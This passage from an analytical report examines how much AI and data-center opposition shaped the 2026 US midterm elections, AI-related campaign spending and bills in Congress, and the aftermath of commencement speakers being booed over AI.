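These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter who calls prices, corruption, health care, the war and AI all major factors can name only one as the most important, and will probably name prices. AI can therefore matter somewhat to most voters and be the top issue for almost none. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on the broader type of question, which lets voters call several issues major factors. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry lobby group, responded to similar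 claims by saying that AI and data centers had scored lowest of the five issues in the exit poll.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who is sympathetic to AI's opponents, argued that Kovacevich was underestimating voters. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) conceded that the economy, the war and anger at Trump mattered more, but said people understood that inequality, data centers and billionaires' campaign money were connected. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard a vaguer complaint from voters that the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control", according to Mills. That complaint resembles the graduates' dislike of hearing that AI was inevitable, but it isn't a specific demand about AI.

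The industry's clearest defeat came in local votes, where opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the places that voted were not typical. But opposition extended beyond those places. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed having a data center built in their community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also included tough positions on data centers in their platforms.

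Opposing a data center is different from booing a speaker who praises AI. People can use ChatGPT every day and still not want a noisy building nearby or a higher electricity bill. Some graduates mentioned the environment, but they talked far more about work.

The results for candidates mostly followed party. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused funds, $44.4 million of it from groups that wanted more regulation. Public First, a network that supports AI safety rules and receives money from Anthropic, backed candidates in both parties. In the races Gage listed, all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. If AI safety had been deciding votes, those Republicans should have done better. Gage warned that the effects of the money were hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

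In Los Angeles, the Democratic incumbent Jimmy Gomez lost his House seat to Angela Gonzales Torres, a challenger from the left who had attacked him for accepting help from an AI industry fund. A good year for Democrats can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that AI money caused it.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. A week later, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, called a similar conclusion uncontroversial, but added that the fight over data centers had been fierce enough to reshape policy in many battlegrounds. On this evidence, Schaefer was wrong to predict that hatred of AI would become the top political issue of the year.

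PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which reports on a survey of about 80,000 voters, found that young voters were less likely to support House Republicans than they had been to support Trump in 2024. Nothing connects that shift to AI in particular, and the unpopular war and high prices are more obvious reasons for it.

### Bills in Congress

The election may have a larger effect on AI than AI had on the result. Hashim expected the new Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He thought a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it. Irwin and colleagues were more cautious, because the winning Democrats held very different views and might divide over AI. As of early December, Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act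 nor anything stronger.

On December 1, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed limits on AI in the midterms and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She bases her argument on the election, and neither her piece nor Hashim's analysis of the results mentions the graduations.

That doesn't prove the boos had no influence. Millions of people watched the clip of Caulfield, and a campaign adviser who saw it may have concluded that attacking AI would be popular. But the same adviser could have drawn that conclusion from polls, electricity bills and a year of data center disputes. Showing that the boos contributed would take evidence such as a candidate who changed position because of them, or a poll that tracked opinion closely enough to show a jump in the second half of May, and neither has come to light.

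### Campuses and later speakers

Few changes at universities can be traced to the boos. In mid-May, Princeton's faculty voted to proctor exams, ending a 133-year-old honor code, but they did so to stop cheating with AI, according to Fortune (2026). Marquette's year of discussions about AI comes closer to answering its critics, though the university gives a different reason for holding them.

Colleges also kept buying automated name readers. Students at West Chester and Northeastern had complained about them well before the failure at Glendale's ceremony made the problem much better known. Those earlier complaints count against the account in Deseret News (2026), which described a change in opinion and said the systems had caused little complaint in 2025.

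The boos most directly affected other speakers and the industry's public relations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded to the viral clips in a long blog post. Pichai told Stanford's graduates that people had been advising him on what not to say. At Harvard, Ronny Chieng built part of his routine around other speakers' praise of AI, and joked that the battle between humans and AI was "at least two months away", according to the Harvard Gazette.

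On May 31 the filmmaker Gregory Nava told graduates of Linfield University in Oregon not to be afraid of AI replacing them, because they had "actual intelligence". Wozniak had used the same pun four weeks earlier, though Nava may have thought of it independently. Nava added that AI was a tool that could never lead, because it had no heart. Owen Schoner, a finance graduate, told the News Register that he already agreed with all of it, having taken classes on AI and philosophy at the same time from professors who debated each other.

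As of December 5, winter ceremonies had offered little further evidence, and no boos over AI had made the news. At the University of Georgia's ceremonies on December 11, Joan Gabel, the chancellor of the University of Pittsburgh, will speak to the undergraduates, and the dean of Georgia's journalism college will speak to the graduate students (Manibusan, 2026, *University of Pittsburgh chancellor, alumna Joan Gabel to deliver Commencement address*). Gabel has a law degree from Georgia and runs a major university, so she would have been a natural choice in any year, though a university that wanted to avoid boos like those Caulfield drew might well choose two academics.
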